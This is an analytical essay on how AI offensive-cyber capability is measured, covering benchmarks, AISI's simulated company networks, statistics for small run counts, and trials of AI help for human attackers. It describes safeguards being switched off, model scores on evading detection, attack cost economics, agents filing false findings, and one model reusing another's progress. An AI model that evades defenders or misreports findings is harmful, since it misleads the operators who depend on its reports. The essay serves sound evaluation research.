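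Such a ceiling matters most when models get close to it. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers. If a model goes from solving 50% of the tasks to solving 60%, its score rises from 45% to 54%, which still shows most of its progress. But a model that solves every task scores 90%, and readers will assume that the other 10% were too hard for it.

Nobody has written exploits for all of ExploitGym's flaws, and Wang and colleagues warn that some may be impossible to exploit. In May 2026, all of their runs together had solved 239 tasks. In November, GPT-6 Cyber solved 48.5% of the tasks, or more than 400, which shows that many of the tasks no model had solved in May can be solved.

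### Saturation

OpenAI has retired both CVE-Bench and its internal capture-the-flag tasks because its models had saturated them. AISI has a similar problem with the narrow tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest ones, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that public benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless" by the end of 2025. Slater sells a service that tests companies' defences with AI agents, so he has a reason to belittle the free alternatives, but the scores mostly support his claim.

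A saturated test still establishes a minimum level of capability, and it can show whether a small or open-weight model has caught up with last year's best. It cannot show how far the best models exceed that minimum, or how large an advance a new model is.

Harder test sets separate the models again for a while. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the top tier. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports on 100 private web tasks in which agents see no source code and must complete four stages in a row. As of late November 2026, the top model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. The comparison does not include Anthropic's stronger Fable models, so 22 is not the limit of current AI. Hard tests can also become easy quickly. When ExploitBench was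 published, the best model reached the top of the ladder on 18 flaws, and less than four months later Astra had a perfect score.

### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation lowers some models' scores more than others'. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks and showed no clear sign of levelling off. Claude Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 successes within the first half hour and gained almost nothing from the extra time. Adding a fixed percentage to every score therefore can't correct for a short time limit.

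Budgets can also change how models compare. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and acting. With 600 turns, the gap narrowed. Lee and Brumley prefer to limit turns because a time limit penalises models that run on slow servers. They point out that the number of turns models took in the same two hours in ExploitGym varied about eightfold.

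Some models give up early, which can lower their scores. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. Opus 4.7 spent an average of only 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and often stopped after deciding that the flaw could not be exploited. Much of the difference in their scores may therefore reflect persistence rather than hacking ability.

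Refusals have a similar effect. With OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 could not take a single action in 88.2% of ExploitGym attempts and made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Removing the filters does not always stop refusals, because training also makes models refuse. In another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking work with its filters on and 2.0% under a programme that removes them for approved defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, complied with 95.0%. A low score caused by refusals shows that a model's safeguards work, but not what the model could do without them.

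Better scaffolding does not always help. Lee and Brumley tried giving models advice partway through a task and replacing their plain scaffold with the developers' own. Both could save time and money, but apart from GPT-5.5's single success, neither got a public model to the top of the ladder. In May 2026, lack of skill seems to have been those models' main limitation.

It is therefore risky to infer a trend from published scores, even when the benchmark has the same name. GPT-5.5 scored 13% on ExploitGym in Wang and colleagues' test and 25.95% in figures that OpenAI published a month later. Neowin reports 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, while Bot Mutiny reports 32.1% for its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The successor did better when OpenAI ran both models on a new, more tightly isolated version of the test, so the change of set-up probably lowered the older model's score by at least seven points.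 The increase from 32.1% to GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% is more reliable, because OpenAI presents the two figures as a direct comparison.

### What a score supports

Once evaluators have ruled out leaks and faults, a high score on isolated tasks shows that an agent has the skills those tasks require. Those skills already matter to anyone who runs unpatched software. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task attempted, or roughly $260 per working exploit. An attacker who knows of a flaw and has an input that triggers it could afford many attempts at that price, though defences like those Wang and colleagues switched off would raise the cost.

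The score does not measure the chance that a real attack would succeed, because test designers give the agent much of what an intruder would have to find out, such as which program is vulnerable, roughly where the flaw is and what success looks like. In a real network, an agent must also choose its targets, remember what it has learned about dozens of machines and notice when a plan has failed. Irregular found in late 2025 that models were good at individual commands but poor at this kind of strategy. Models have improved a great deal since then, but separate tasks cannot measure how much better they have become at strategy, because no task depends on the outcome of the one before.

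These tests also do not show whether an agent could avoid being caught. An ExploitGym agent can crash its target repeatedly and ask for a fresh copy each time, but a company whose server keeps crashing may investigate. A few private suites do include tasks on evading detection. OpenAI reports that when Irregular tested Astra on its Atomic Tasks, the model's average success rate was 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation but 52% in evasion. These evasion tasks are separate exercises, whereas an intruder has to stay unnoticed throughout an attack.

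## Tests on simulated company networks

On a cyber range, an agent must solve each problem before it can start the next, and it has to work out for itself what the next problem is. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI moved from public capture-the-flag puzzles to its own networks because the puzzles were unrealistic, were too simple, and poorly represented defenders' monitoring.

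A password found on one machine may only become useful hours later on another, and by then the scaffold may have condensed the part of the record that contained it. When a plan fails, the agent must decide whether to repair it or try something else. Because the attack is long, evaluators can measure how far a failed attempt got.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, one of AISI's first two ranges, simulates a small, weakly defended company. The agent starts with access to the network and tries to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. In April 2026, AISI estimated that the whole attack would take human experts 20 hours. Its earlier paper on the range, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours, so any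 statement that a model can do "20 hours of expert work" is rough.

That paper compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 9.8. The best single run had a larger budget and completed 22 of the 32 steps. Those 22 steps are 69% of the attack but only about 6 of its estimated 14 hours of work. Because the last ten steps contain more than half the work, a step count makes an unfinished attack look closer to success than it is.

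Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. In April, with 100 million tokens per attempt, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, as many as the best run in the earlier comparison. Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16. Mythos Preview's three successful runs each completed all 32 steps, so its seven failed runs must have averaged about 18. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

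A small gain in skill can greatly increase how often an agent completes a long attack. In the earlier simplified example of a 32-step attack without retries, an agent with a 96.3% chance of passing each step finishes 30% of the time, and one with a 98.4% chance finishes 60% of the time. This helps explain how, within a few months, models went from never finishing to finishing regularly.

Cooling Tower, the second range, ends in an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. The best models in early 2026 completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and none got past the third. In April, Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range. It got stuck in the part of the network that runs ordinary office systems, so its failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts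 and was the first model to do so.

### More tokens, more steps

AISI's researchers found that progress on the ranges grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget:

steps completed ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens)

Here *a* and *b* depend on the model and the range. Each tenfold increase in the token budget adds *b* steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

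Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, so *b* was about 6 for that model, and doubling the budget added nearly two steps. If the pattern continued, Opus 4.6 would need a billion tokens to average 22 steps and roughly 40 billion to average 32. Mythos Preview, the newer model, reached 22 with 100 million. On this range, switching to Mythos Preview therefore added about as many steps as a tenfold increase in the budget would have added for Opus 4.6.

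The formula only describes the budgets that AISI tested. An agent that lacks the skill for some step may stay stuck there however many tokens it gets. Even so, the finding matters for judging attackers, because someone without the technical skill to write a better scaffold can still pay for a longer run.

### Harder networks

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower both contained a weak route that AISI had planted for the agents to find. After Mythos Preview's success, AISI built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency.

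*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes two simulated company networks that each contain a planted attack route. Doing Life is a small network with antivirus software on every machine, and the attack takes 23 steps. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and reached step 19 on average. In Doing Life Advanced, the agent starts outside the network without any login details and must get in through a vulnerable website. Mythos 5 never completed that version, though its best run reached step 21. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, now does about as well on these networks.

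Zero Energy is the hardest of the series. It took AISI five months to design, build and secure, with help from the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for the office, management, and research and development. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts, and software on the machines that looks for signs of attack. AISI tells the agent only its goal, which is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division.

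AISI planted no route to that goal, whereas the designers of an ordinary range build in a solution and so know that one exists. Specialists had reviewed Zero Energy's design for weaknesses, and it was possible that no agent would ever get through. An agent that did would have found a way in that the builders had not intended.

AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results in December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it, although AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped. Mythos 5 also failed in all 12 of its attempts.

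| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 |
| Median time per solve | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost per solve | $168 | $429 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, leads with that run, but it is the best of twelve, and the typical run took almost three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) warns against comparing the model's five hours with AISI's five months, because the five months went into building the network, and no human team's time for attacking it is available. The medians are more useful. By median, the newer model reached the same goal in about a third of the time and for less than half the cost, and these figures need no adjustment for money spent on failures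 because every completed run succeeded.

The models' methods surprised AISI as much as their success rate. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. The Zero Energy results are strong evidence that the best models have overcome much of the weakness in strategy that Irregular found in late 2025. AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to place both models in "Critical", the highest category of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. One of the criteria for that category is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

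### How the conditions affect the result

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs measured what the models can do without the restrictions a customer would face. Other conditions also affect how well the result applies to a real company.

Most importantly, a misconfiguration gave the agents more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but AISI treats the runs as beginning from "assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold in the network. The 12 successes are therefore evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do once inside, but they don't show that it could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

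The range was still hard with the head start, since Sol never finished it. The head start is also realistic, because intruders often begin with a stolen password or an employee they have tricked. The result should alarm companies that rely on keeping everyone out, but it provides little evidence about how likely an agent is to get past a company's outer defences. The best evidence on that comes from Doing Life Advanced, where Mythos 5 failed every time.

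AISI also left out some protections. It switched off a group of Windows features that includes protection for stored login details, because they did not work well on simulated machines. This may have mattered, as the agents' goal was to obtain an administrator's powers. The machines' security updates dated from before September 2026, so the agents faced some flaws that a diligent company would have fixed by November, when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. That probably helped GPT-6 Astra less than it seems. Its training data ended before June and AISI kept the range cut off from the internet, so it could not have read about flaws disclosed over the summer and would have had to find them itself. (In the July test that led to AISI's incident report, agents did have internet access.)

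The network was also smaller than most companies' networks. It had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that real organisations accumulate. These omissions could make an attack easier or harder, because an intruder in a large company has more to search through, but also more mistakes to exploit and real users to fool. AISI concedes that a network without cloud services is unusual today, so skill on Zero Energy may carry over only partly to the systems most companies use.

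The test may understate what the models can do, partly because AISI did not let a person steer the agents or try to find the best possible scaffold. AISI describes the result as a lower bound.

Irregular, a second evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is probably compatible with AISI's findings, because the two organisations seem to have tested different things. Many of Irregular's hardest challenges require the agent to break a single, well-secured piece of real software or hardware. A network has many products and connections between them, and an attacker needs only one combination that works, so a company can buy well-secured products and still have a network that an agent can take over.

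### How much a dozen runs can show

Runs on a range are long and expensive, so evaluators rarely do more than ten or twelve. A 95% confidence interval gives the underlying success rates that are compatible with the number of successes. The intervals below are exact, meaning they are calculated directly from the probability of each possible count rather than from an approximation that fails for small numbers. They assume that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed.

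| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer checkpoint on The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Newer checkpoint on Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Any model that fails ten times | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos 5 on Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0% to 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
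| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The interval for 12 of 12 is the easiest to check. An agent with success rate *p* wins twelve times in a row with probability *p*¹². At *p* = 0.74 this is about 2.5%, so lower rates would make the result very surprising. For 3 of 10, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would. (The limit of 26% given earlier for ten failures puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The table splits it between the two sides, which gives 31%.)

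The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint succeeded at The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the older one, but a gap this large could easily be due to chance. If the two checkpoints were equally skilled and the 9 successes were distributed at random among the 20 runs, one checkpoint would have at least three more successes than the other 37% of the time (in 62,120 of 167,960 possible arrangements).

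With ten runs each, the newer version would have needed 9 successes against the older version's 3 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. AISI would have needed over 40 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a real improvement from 30% to 60%. The newer version probably was better, since it also completed Cooling Tower, but the solve counts on The Last Ones aren't enough to establish that on their own.

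Equal solve counts can be just as misleading. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, but one could have a true success rate of 15% and the other 55%. Average step counts help somewhat, because each run is scored from 0 to 32 rather than as solved or unsolved. They also show differences between models that never finish, which all have a solve count of zero.

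One genuine success is enough to prove a capability, so the three successes on Cooling Tower showed that the newer checkpoint could complete it, though its reliability remained very uncertain. Small samples can also reveal very large differences between models. If two equally skilled models had each run Zero Energy 12 times and 12 of the 24 runs had succeeded, the chance that one model had all the successes would be less than one in a million. GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore almost certainly better than Mythos 5 on this network.

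The interval of 74% to 100% applies only to Zero Energy, and that limitation matters more than the interval's width. All twelve runs were on this one network, and a model with the right skill for its particular weaknesses will probably succeed every time. The interval therefore doesn't show how many well-secured companies GPT-6.2 Astra could compromise. To estimate that, AISI would need to test many different networks, and running the model once on each of twelve networks would be more informative than repeating the same test. Similarly, AISI left its cyber ranges out of its time-horizon estimates because it had only two at the time.

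Test runs can also fail to be independent of each other. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made. Evaluators have to reset everything between runs to prevent this. Real defenders face the same problem if they only partly clean up after an intrusion, because the next agent may be able to continue where the last one stopped.

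### The missing defenders

None of AISI's published range results involved anyone trying to stop the attack. Zero Energy added automatic protection that could block some actions, but it had no security team to read the alerts, investigate and shut the intruder out. AISI had said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. More than a year before that, Ghanem had criticized older tests for representing monitoring poorly.

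The threat an agent poses to a company depends partly on how often defenders catch its actions, which the ranges do not measure. Suppose, for illustration, that an intrusion requires 500 actions that a defender might notice, and that being caught once ends it. If defenders catch one such action in 1,000, an otherwise perfect agent still succeeds 61% of the time. If they catch one in 100, it succeeds less than 1% of the time. An agent that scores 12 out of 12 could therefore be a grave threat to one company and a minor one to another.

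Attacks could be profitable even at the lower success rate. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt, one success would take about 150 attempts and roughly $25,000 in computing, which is less than a large ransom would bring in. This comparison leaves out the other harms that failed attempts would cause the attacker.

The limited evidence suggests that stealth has not improved along with other skills. On Irregular's private tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% for evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. In vulnerability research and exploitation, Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%, and in simulated network attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 94%. This comparison covers only two models from one developer. The threat to a monitored company may still have grown, because an agent that finishes sooner has less time to be caught.

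Some researchers have started to add defenders to simulated networks. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes "dynamic" cyber ranges, where one AI attacks while another defends. In early experiments, AI defenders made attacks less successful in some settings but did not stop them everywhere. Alias Robotics promotes AI-driven defence, so it has an interest in showing that such defenders are needed, and an AI defending a test network runs no risk of locking out hundreds of employees by mistake. The experiments still show that results from an undefended network can change considerably when a defender is active.

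RAND also wants tests with active defenders, but warns that they are much more complex and expensive. Human defenders differ in skill, get tired and learn between runs, so an evaluator can't repeat a test under the same conditions. AI defenders are easier to reset, but a score against them depends on which model is defending and may be out of date when a better one appears. Evaluators would have to report the defender's capability as well as the attacker's, which would take more runs.

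An undefended range is fairly realistic for many organisations. A small firm or local clinic may have antivirus software but nobody to read its warnings at night, and a GPT-6.2 Astra attack of median length could start on Friday evening and finish by Saturday morning. Zero Energy is a poor guide to the risk for a bank with a round-the-clock security team, however, because the range has no defenders. The NCSC responded to the results by urging organisations to reassess their resilience.

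## Experiments that compare or combine AI with people

Benchmarks and cyber ranges measure what an AI system can do on its own, but not how much it helps a particular kind of person. AI might save experts a few hours, which would make existing attackers a little faster, or it might let people who could never break into networks before do so, which would add new attackers. To distinguish these effects, researchers have to include people in their experiments and find out how they would have done without AI.

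### Why researchers randomise

A randomised controlled trial randomly assigns people to attempt a task with or without AI. It compares two groups because anyone who tried the task both ways would already have experience of it on the second attempt. With enough participants, the groups will be about equally skilled, patient and motivated, so a clear difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

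Hacking contests show why random assignment matters. In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to 120 teams that used AI agents and 958 that did not, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the teams with agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others, or 1.69 times among the top 5%. But teams were not randomly assigned to use agents. At a later Hack The Box contest, 17 of the top 25 teams had them, so strong teams seem especially likely to adopt AI, and some of the lead held by teams with agents may come from skill they already had. The data therefore do not establish that AI boosts elite teams and hinders rookies, as the IT Brief headline claims.

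The comparison between the best teams is also misleading. One human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best team with agents solved 32. But there were eight times as many human-only teams, so they were more likely to include an exceptional one.

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes difficulties with randomised trials, based on interviews with 16 people who had run trials of this kind. Real criminals do not volunteer, so researchers recruit students or professionals with different motives. Participants know whether they have AI, which can affect how hard they try. People in the comparison group can also cheat by secretly using a chatbot, which is much easier than obtaining an experimental drug in a medical trial.

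### RAND's trial

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the resulting trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in security. Half got access to AI. Participants had eight hours to work on three attack chains, which covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They worked as chatbots, so participants had to carry out the advice themselves.

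Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or encouragement to get started but helped less with the later stages. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These speed differences were not significant either, and they are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who gave up. If AI helps some slow novices finish who would otherwise have failed, they lower the AI group's average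 speed, and the true benefit is larger than the speed difference suggests.

In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those, about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-up messages. AISI, however, switched safeguards off in its range tests. RAND's trial therefore better reflects what an ordinary customer would gain from a chatbot than what someone who has found a way around the safeguards would gain.

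### What the trial could detect

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

Suppose a trial has 40 novices in each group, and AI raises the completion rate from 20% to 38%. The trial would find a statistically significant difference only about 40% of the time. Researchers would need about 100 novices in each group to reach the conventional target of 80%. If the smaller trial did observe an 18-point rise, the 95% confidence interval would run from slightly below zero to about 37 points, so the result would be compatible both with AI having no effect and with AI nearly tripling the completion rate.

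Showing that novices benefit more than technical people is even harder, because the uncertainty in the estimates for the two groups adds up. Aguirre and colleagues therefore call their evidence for this limited. The typical trial is no larger than theirs. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants.

The failures on the harder chains are more informative. If 78 people with AI all fail at a task, the true success rate for such people is probably below 4%. So RAND had good evidence that 2025 chatbots did not enable people like its participants to complete those chains in a working day, and recruiting more people would not have changed this conclusion much. But when nearly everyone fails, completion rates cannot show whether AI helped people get further before they got stuck. Researchers have to score the intermediate steps to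 find that out.

### The retest

RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and computing cost less than $20 in total. RAND reports that the prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge and that people intervened only when a process hung.

| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models up to August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
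| Form | Chatbots that gave advice | An agent that ran commands itself |
| People | 157 recruited participants, half without AI | No recruited participants |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |

The factors in the first three rows changed together, so the two studies cannot show how much each contributed. To find out, RAND would have to run the missing combinations: the 2025 models as agents, the 2026 models as chatbots, and recruited novices with Claude Code.

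Other evidence suggests that both the models and the change from chatbot to agent mattered. On AISI's simulated company network The Last Ones, newer models got much further than older ones with the same token budget. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) recorded 41 contestants using a chat assistant during a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. The contestants often limited progress more than the model did. They left out details it needed, and less experienced ones repeated a request in the hope of a better answer. The study also ran twelve combinations of agent software and Claude models on the same challenges. The best scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for $96.32, which would have placed it second among the teams. This comparison isn't clean either, because the agent score is the best of twelve and the contestants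 could choose other models, but it suggests that a model can do better when nobody has to relay its instructions.

RAND's title places offensive cyber "within reach of novices", but no novices took part in the retest. RAND's researchers knew that the challenges could be solved, and they could recognise a hung process. RAND's inference is still reasonable, given how simple the prompts were, and a small study could check it if the effect is very large. If five novices with the agent all completed a hard chain and five without it all failed, a split that complete would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (in 2 of 252 possible arrangements).

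### How a sound result goes out of date

The retest does not show that the trial was wrong, because Aguirre and colleagues measured what certain chatbots did for certain people in late 2025. But RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, nearly four months after the release of Opus 4.6. When policymakers could first read that AI gave little significant uplift, anyone could already pay for a model that would solve every challenge when run as an agent. The retest appeared four weeks after the trial was published.

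Trial results go out of date like this because trials are slow. Researchers have to design tasks, recruit people, supervise them and analyse the results, then get the report through review. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that a trial is "not a static benchmark that you can just re-run". An evaluator can run a benchmark on a new model the day it comes out, but a trial needs new participants each time.

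The AI can change during a trial. Another interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had begun to refuse more requests although its name had not changed. If an update like this reaches everyone at once, the researchers are measuring the effect of a changing product. If it reaches only some of the AI group, the participants are no longer receiving the same treatment. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the study ends.

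People's skill with AI also changes. A trial measures how well people use AI now, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how well they will use it after a few years of practice. Someone who has never used a chatbot may get little from it on the first day but a good deal after six months.

In a similar case from biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had 153 novices attempt a laboratory workflow with either AI or only the internet. The completion rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, used the participants' notebooks and conversations to trace part of the failure to bad advice from the models. Some readers had instead concluded that the novices lacked a manual skill that no text could give them. In one task, 56 people with AI had apparently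 chosen the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had actually used the right materials and the right method, so the success rate at the manual step could have been as high as 41%. The models had often given bad advice, but 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

When a trial shows that a model helps novices, the result tends to stay valid longer than a null result, because later models will usually help at least as much unless developers add stronger safeguards. A null result doesn't rule out that later models will help, so its age is better judged by the models tested than by the publication date. The retest, too, reflects only the time it was run. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that newer models had beaten AISI's hardest range by December 2026.

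### A trial in which people had agents

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent trial that tested an agent instead of a chatbot. It studied penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises someone to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 participants by experience and randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each participant then spent eight hours attacking an identical copy of a test network.

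Participants with AI made an average of 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for those without it. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI made more. If AI had no effect, a split at least that lopsided would happen about four times in 10,000. Among participants with AI, 65% made findings on the internal network, compared with 15% of those without it. However, the participant with the highest score worked without AI.

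Yu and colleagues detected a clear effect with a quarter as many participants as RAND, partly because the effect was so large. Their design also helped, because pairing removed much of the variation in skill and counting findings gives more information than recording who finished. However, RAND's novices might not have gained as much, because they would have known less about where to direct the agent.

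When the same agent ran without a person, it made 22 findings but never reached the internal network. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that getting further in still requires people. Some cases fit that view. One participant kept going after the AI reported that it had no options left, and later got inside, while another accepted a similar report and stopped. But Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone only once, and an agent just as likely to get inside as the assisted participants would fail on a single attempt 35% of the time.

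AI also made participants less careful to stay within the agreed limits. Fifteen of the 20 people with AI took at least one action against a system outside those limits, compared with two of the 20 without it. The AI group's reports also needed more checking, because reviewers rejected about a quarter of its findings, compared with about a fifth of the other group's.

### Professionals and agents on a live network

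*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a large university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. The team, mostly from Stanford University, had ten professionals and several agents look for flaws in it. The professionals worked for about ten hours each. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that assigns work to other models in parallel, and a separate component that checks findings before it submits them. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

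Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity and for severity, and the total score was their sum:

score = Σ (*TC* + *W*)

*W* ranged from 1 for a minor piece of information to 8 for a critical flaw. *TC* was higher for flaws that were harder to find and exploit. A participant who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a few points instead of gaining the exploitation part of *TC*.

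| Participant | Submissions | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent (a research agent) with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Lin and colleagues designed both the agent and the scoring, but the ranking mostly does not depend on their formula. ARTEMIS still beats nine professionals on severity points alone, and it beats eight on complexity points alone or on the number of valid findings. However, each version ran only once, and Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for proper statistical tests.

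False positives were the agents' clearest weakness. Of the professionals' 71 submissions, 69 were valid, compared with 9 of 11 for ARTEMIS with the mix of models and 6 of 11 with GPT-5. In one case ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. It also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found, because it could not work properly with a graphical interface. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers refused to load the page.

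In their summary, Lin and colleagues compare a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The $18 version used GPT-5 and beat five of the ten professionals, one of them by 0.2 points. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional's average wage. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them.

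GPT-5 scored 53.2, 38.6 or 19.4 depending on the scaffold. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the capture-the-flag puzzles in Cybench and CyAgent solved 45.9%, so the benchmark barely indicated how far apart they would be on a real network. The result is also relevant to one of the combinations that RAND's studies did not test. The two versions of ARTEMIS used models including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which RAND's participants had as chatbots. Models of that generation could already do skilled work in a scaffold built by experts, even though novices who chatted with them got little significant help.

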